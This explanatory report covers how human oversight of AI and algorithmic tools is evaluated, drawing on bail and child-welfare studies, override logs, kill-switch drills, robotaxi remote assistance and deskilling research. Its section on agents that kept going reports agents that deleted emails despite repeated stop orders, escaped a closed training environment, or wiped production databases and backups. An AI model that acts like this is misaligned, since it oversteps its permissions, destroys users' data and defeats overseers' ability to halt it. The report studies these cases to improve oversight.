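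A strict judge can have a low misconduct rate simply by releasing few people, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

1. They calculated what share of defendants the judge released, and how many of those committed misconduct.
2. They identified the group the tool would have released at that rate, namely the defendants with the lowest risk scores.
3. Judges had detained some of that group, so the researchers used the differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in it had gone free.
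4. They subtracted this estimate from the judge's actual misconduct rate. A positive result meant that the judge had done worse than the tool.

On average, judges' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. These results depend heavily on chance assignment. Without it, and with no assumption about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

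The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, so override rates would not have distinguished them. They seem to have differed in how they used information the tool didn't have. Worse judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also reacted to unrelated events. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that their release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points after they heard a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, better judges attached more importance to mental health, drug use and ability to pay.

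A court couldn't use these results to rank its judges, though. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise, even with an average of about 600 cases each. They also assume that judges care only about misconduct, the only aim the law allows at this stage.

This assumption would fail in sentencing, where judges may also consider punishment and deterrence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on a risk tool in Virginia. Judges were more lenient than the tool advised towards some defendants because of their age, marital status or job, which may have been a reasonable use of discretion. They also gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool advised, which is much harder to defend. The tool's influence on sentences declined over time, so judges showed no sign of becoming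 more dependent on it.

Overrides also increased racial disparities in Kentucky. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that judges there ignored recommendations for leniency more often when the defendant was Black than when a similar defendant was white. Yet Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases with and without recommendations and found that a lenient one made a lenient bail decision 30–40% more likely in marginal cases. One possible reason is that following the recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if the defendant commits another crime. Judges may therefore accept a recommendation partly to protect themselves, so evaluators shouldn't treat acceptance as independent evidence that the tool was right.

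A tool isn't always a better predictor than the person using it. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised trial of a risk score in court, which covered 1,891 cases. Decisions made with the score matched its recommendation 70% of the time, but their error rate didn't differ significantly from that of decisions made without it. The tool's own recommendations had more errors than the decisions made without the score, and were unnecessarily harsh about cash bail. The trial evaluated only one judge, so it can't show how much judges vary.

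### What happened when the scores were wrong?

The strongest evidence that overrides can correct a system comes from child welfare. Soon after Allegheny County introduced its risk tool in August 2016, a software fault began to give some families the wrong score. For example, the database sometimes returned a zero for events that had happened in a family's history. Because the county disclosed the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores staff had seen with the scores they should have seen, using data on 11,802 referrals.

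Staff did not follow the displayed scores blindly, since how often they investigated families with the same displayed score depended on whether it was right. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. They were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the cases that the tool labelled "mandatory" by mistake, compared with 66% of all cases with that label. They closed the other 43% of the wrongly labelled cases, even though this required a supervisor's approval.

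De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the staff's success. Staff could still open the original records, which didn't have the fault, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. Newer staff who had always worked with a score might do less well.

The "right" score in this study is what the tool would have calculated from correct data, not ground truth about whether a child was in danger. The researchers recalculated it later, when some case records had changed, so some of the apparent skill could come from information that staff helped to add after their decision. Later events do support the staff's choices, however. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This outcome, too, exists only for families whom staff chose to investigate.

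Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that county staff, who could override the tool, made decisions with smaller racial disparities than the tool would have produced alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in disparities when the county introduced the tool. These findings can both be true because the first study compares staff decisions with the tool's, while the second compares staff decisions before and after they had the tool.

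*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county that avoided the missing-outcome problem. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned whether the team discussing a family could see a similar risk score. Teams were free to ignore the score, and they recorded looking at it in at least 73% of the cases where it was available. The researchers then obtained statewide hospital records, which covered children whether or not anyone had investigated their families.

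Children whose teams had access to the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). Investigations shifted towards children at greater risk of harm, though teams didn't carry out more investigations overall or simply investigate more children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed.

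This is better evidence than high override accuracy would be, because it measures what happened to the children. No group of families had decisions made by the tool alone, so the evidence doesn't directly show that people improved on the tool. Grimon and Mills estimated that comparison and concluded that teams with the score probably did better than the score alone would have.

### Local knowledge or added noise?

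The bail and child-welfare results support opposite views of human discretion. One view is that overrides let people use knowledge about a case that the system doesn't have. The other is that people react to irrelevant details, treat similar cases differently and bring in their own biases, all of which a consistent tool would avoid.

The different results probably have a lot to do with the work itself. In Colorado, the tool didn't use the current allegation, so teams always had important information that it lacked. About five people discussed each family and had to agree. The bail judges usually decided alone, from a written report, before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They also had some information that the tool didn't use, but most of them used it badly.

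Extra information therefore doesn't by itself justify an override. An organisation should check whether its reviewers' extra information predicts the outcome and whether they give it the right weight. The answer may differ between reviewers, as it did among the judges, so a ban on overrides could prevent good ones as well as bad ones. If the organisation can't yet tell good overrides from bad, a random audit would be a better first step than a target override rate.

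### What should a log contain?

Evaluators can do these analyses only if someone recorded the right details at the time.

| What to record | Why it matters later |
|---|---|
| Exactly what the reviewer saw, including the score, warning and any explanation | A recalculated score may differ from the one on the screen |
| The version of the model and its settings | A change in overrides may come from an update rather than from the reviewers |
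| When the output appeared and when the reviewer decided | Very short reviews may be a formality, though long ones may include a lunch break |
| Who reviewed the case and how it reached them | Evaluators can compare reviewers fairly only if they know how cases were assigned |
| The reviewer's decision and what they did instead | A rejection alone doesn't show whether the replacement was better |
| The reason, with any information the system lacked | An auditor can check whether the reason was true and relevant |
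| The eventual outcome, its date and its source, or a note that it is unknown | A blank may otherwise look like a good outcome |

The Allegheny study depended on the first of these, because De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't reproduce the fault afterwards. Without the stored scores, they wouldn't have known what staff had seen.

Recording all this by hand would take too long. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), which proposes a design for clinical AI, warns that even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation would be intolerable when staff handle dozens an hour. It recommends letting clinicians accept, modify or reject each recommendation in one or two clicks, while software links each rejection to what the clinician did next for the same patient. It advises building this in from the first patient, because nobody can recover the missing details later. The software can also record the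 version and times. Organisations could ask for a written reason only in a random sample of cases, which might produce more careful answers than requiring staff to choose from a menu of reasons, such as "will monitor", every time.

Analysts also need to check that the log is correct. In *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) compared a sample of 65 logged alerts from a Canadian hospital with patients' charts and could confirm that clinicians had been shown 57 of them (88%). For those, the log was right about who saw the alert, when it appeared and whether they overrode it. Without this check, an analyst might have blamed clinicians for ignoring alerts that may never have appeared on their screens.

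## Can people still step in, and in time?

A log can show that an overseer rejected an output but not whether the rejection had any effect. The agent may already have sent an email, for example, or may have continued despite the rejection. People who notice a problem can *stop* the system, *undo* what it has done, *take over* the task, or *escalate* it to someone with more authority or expertise. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight is an illusion if an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm but gives them no power to do it.

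### The time condition

An intervention prevents harm only if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{execute}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Here $t_{\text{harm}}$ is the time from the start of the fault until the damage exceeds what the organisation can accept.

Suppose an agent starts deleting the wrong records at 10 a second, and the person supervising it needs 40 seconds to halt it: 25 to notice, 10 to decide and 5 to use the control. By then the agent has deleted 400 records. If the organisation could cope with losing 100, the time to harm is 10 seconds and the person is 30 seconds late. Even a stop button that worked instantly would leave 350 records deleted. Slowing the agent to under 2.5 deletions a second, or having software pause it after 50, would help more.

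An average halt time can hide the worst cases. If nine halts take 30 seconds and the tenth takes 130, the average is only 40 seconds, but the system affects 1,300 records during the slowest halt. Evaluators should therefore compare the time to harm with the slow halt times.

In *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, Hemingway (2026) tests four controls: a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause for human approval, and a breaker that detects when an agent is stuck in a loop. The ceiling and the loop breaker don't depend on anyone's reaction time, so they suit agents that act faster than people can. Hemingway also recommends that controls *fail closed*, meaning that a fault in the control stops the agent.

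### Running a drill

| Control | What to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Time from the alarm until the agent's last action takes effect | The screen says "stopped" while queued jobs continue |
| Undo | Share of actions that staff can reverse, and how long it takes | The few irreversible actions may do most of the harm |
| Takeover | Whether the person finishes the task correctly from where the system left off | Someone can take control quickly without understanding the situation |
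| Escalation | Time until someone with the authority to decide gives an answer | An automatic acknowledgement counts as a reply |

As with planted-error tests, staff shouldn't know when a drill will happen. The evaluator runs the agent on a copy of the data and has it begin a harmless version of a serious fault. The evaluator then records when the fault starts, the alarm sounds, someone responds, they use the control, and the agent's last action takes effect. Some drills should happen at night, during holidays and when the usual overseer is away. Interruption rates in coding-agent logs can't replace this test because they measure how often people press stop, not how quickly everything stops.

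The evaluator should also restore the data from the backup, since an untested backup may not work. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and staff can reverse 950 file edits but not 50 emails to customers, the reversible share is 95%. Whether that is good enough depends on what the emails contained.

Drills can also show whether staff have the authority to use the control. If an overseer notices the fault in 10 seconds and then spends 15 minutes looking for a manager, the delay counts towards $t_{\text{decide}}$, and a better alarm won't shorten it. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* discusses whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should be able to shut down AI that is part of a company's software. A shutdown can also disrupt services that depend on the system, so people may hesitate for good reason. The organisation should decide in advance who may stop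 which systems, and avoid punishing staff for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary.

A few successful drills prove little, because it takes 59 in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 California's governor ordered state officials to promote a kill switch for the most advanced models and check regularly that it works.

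### Agents that kept going

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she approved. The inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting emails.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account with a description of her screenshot. She told the agent not to do that at 6:01 pm, told it to stop at 6:02 and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that commenters told her a plain "stop" was hard-coded as a command. If they were right, a stop control existed, but Yue was alarmed and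 didn't use the exact wording it needed. A drill with people who hadn't memorised the command could have revealed this problem. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) lists only one news report of the case, and the evidence is essentially Yue's own account.

On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a closed training environment. Stan reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. More than 90% of the time between the first query and the halt came after the acknowledgement. This was a training run rather than a deployed system, but it shows why evaluators should measure response time until the system stops, not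 just until someone acknowledges the alert.

In other cases, nobody could have intervened in time. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) describes an agent that took nine seconds to delete a rental-software company's live database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage. The person in the earlier example, who needs 40 seconds, would have been 31 seconds late. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the company eventually recovered the data, but not soon enough to spare its customers.

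TechRadar's *'I broke something'* covers a similar case, known only from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. A coding agent deleted about 48,000 working files in under two minutes, along with the stored history the developer would have used to restore them. In both cases the agent could delete what was needed to undo its mistake. An undo test should therefore include backups, and at least one copy should be somewhere the agent can't reach.

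### Taking over a moving car

Researchers have studied takeover most thoroughly in partly automated cars, where the driver may have to resume control at short notice. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that the average take-over time was typically about 2.7 seconds. People took longer if they were holding a device such as a phone. They took less time if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which modestly supports the use of drills.

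Drivers vary widely in how long they take to resume control from an automated car. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds when there was no emergency. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no need to hurry, so these times don't predict how quickly they would take over in an emergency.

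Drivers who take over from an automated car may have their hands on the wheel before they are back in control. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. An evaluator who timed only the first touch of the wheel would miss most of that period. Similarly, an office worker who takes over a half-finished case from an AI system needs time to work out what it has already done, and timing only the moment of takeover would miss this.

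The best-known official investigation is of a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car with an operator at the wheel killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The car sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact.

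The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber's inadequate oversight of its operators. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, and managers rarely reviewed the recordings that could have shown how operators behaved and whether they were still able to intervene.

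### Remote help for driverless cars

Driverless cars can send requests for help to people in an operations centre. In early 2026 Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox answered questions from US senator Edward Markey about these remote assistants. At most of the companies, an assistant can only give advice, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle, which the car's software can accept or reject. Tesla also lets assistants drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training, so there was no evidence of how well it works in an emergency.

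Waymo says in its letter that its remote assistants respond in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time they need to read the request and answer. About 70 assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Waymo adds that the car usually resolves the problem itself before anyone replies. But none of the seven companies would disclose how often assistants intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

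The Senate report closely examines *latency*, the time a signal takes to travel between car and assistant. Average one-way latency ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard limits it. Latency matters greatly for remote driving, but for advice that takes several seconds, a 100-millisecond difference between two centres is small compared with the time a person needs to understand the scene or to become available.

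On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and slowed responses. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. City officials complained that Waymo took almost an hour to respond in one case.

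A centre that normally answers in seconds can fall this far behind when requests arrive faster than its assistants can handle them. In a hypothetical centre, 70 assistants who each need 30 seconds per request can handle 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 200, the queue grows by 60 a minute, and after half an hour a new request waits about 13 minutes. A drill with one stranded car would not reveal this delay, so evaluators also need to simulate many simultaneous requests.

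Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, also noticed some robotaxis blocking others in pictures of the blackout. Assistants may need to move certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests. California has also set time limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces that companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* explains that officials can also electronically order driverless vehicles out of an emergency zone, and that fleets then have two minutes to leave. Digital Policy Alert gives 1 July 2026 as the start date for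 the emergency-response rules. A city could check both limits with unannounced drills, though a company could answer a call within 30 seconds and still not solve the problem.

A quick answer can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about an incident involving a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The empty car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

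All seven companies had told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but this car followed such advice from a human assistant, which made its behaviour worse. Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence. The NTSB places the assistant in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines probably doesn't explain the bad advice. Waymo measures both how accurate assistants' answers are and how long they take. Testing assistants on recorded scenes with known answers, some during a simulated rush, would show whether they become less accurate as they speed up.

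### Do overseers lose their skills?

To take over from an AI system, people must also still be able to do the job themselves. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for *adenomas*, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to highlight possible growths. Afterwards, doctors used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date.

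The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced with 648 that doctors did without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, with no group of doctors who went without it throughout. Patients may have differed between the two periods, although the drop remained after statistical adjustment. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of examinations had risen from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The rate with AI was 25.3%, which was also lower than before its introduction. A change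 in patients or workload could explain both declines, although weaker skills could have affected the AI-assisted examinations too.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. Doctors may have become less attentive without losing any ability, in which case a reminder might help more than retraining. The study is a good reason to test whether AI causes loss of skill, but it doesn't establish that it does. A stronger follow-up would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres, then have every centre work without it for a while. This would measure the skilling effect that Wang and Baiocchi define. Extending the period without AI would show whether detection recovers.

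*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots practise flying without autopilot. It also calls for rules that require a demonstrated ability to override the system. Both proposals are sensible, but an organisation should check whether the practice works. It could have overseers handle a small random sample of cases unaided, have their work scored independently, and track each person's results over several months.

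### Monotony, workload and breaks

Even a skilled overseer may not stay alert. In the experiments described in Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported occasional double jumps. They missed more of them after the first half-hour, but a half-hour rest between half-hour spells prevented the decline. Watching also takes more effort than it appears to, as Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews concluded in their review of later experiments, *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008). Many of these tasks were far simpler than reviewing an AI system's work, so half an hour isn't a universal limit.

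Faas and colleagues warn that oversight can become monotonous and stressful, and can take experts away from the part of the job they know best. They use the SMART model of good work (stimulating, mastery, autonomous, relational and tolerable). In a benefits office, this might mean mixing review with ordinary casework, telling reviewers which errors they missed, letting them choose how to check, giving them colleagues to consult, and limiting the queue. Experts in the workshops asked for several of these things, including a clear role and contact with other overseers, but these too were preferences rather than test results.

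Companies that employ remote assistants have chosen very different working hours.

| Company | Typical shift | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night | Lunch and other breaks, away from the workstation |
| May Mobility | About 8 hours, including lunch | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
| Tesla | 7.5 hours of active work | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 minutes for lunch |
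| Waymo | 9 hours | Assistants can log out when tired, and others take over their requests |

The companies described these policies but didn't show how they affect performance. The jobs also differ, since Waymo's assistants answer one request after another instead of watching a car continuously, so they may be overloaded more often than bored. Waymo also suspends an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake until they retrain. This protects passengers from a repeated error, but it could discourage assistants from reporting their own mistakes.

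An employer could test whether its breaks are adequate by randomly assigning volunteers to different schedules on different days and planting errors for them to catch throughout the shift. If they catch fewer errors or respond more slowly just before a break than just after it, the breaks are probably too far apart. Staff should be able to log out when they feel tired, but they should still have scheduled breaks, because they may be slow to notice that they're tired or may not want to leave colleagues with a full queue.
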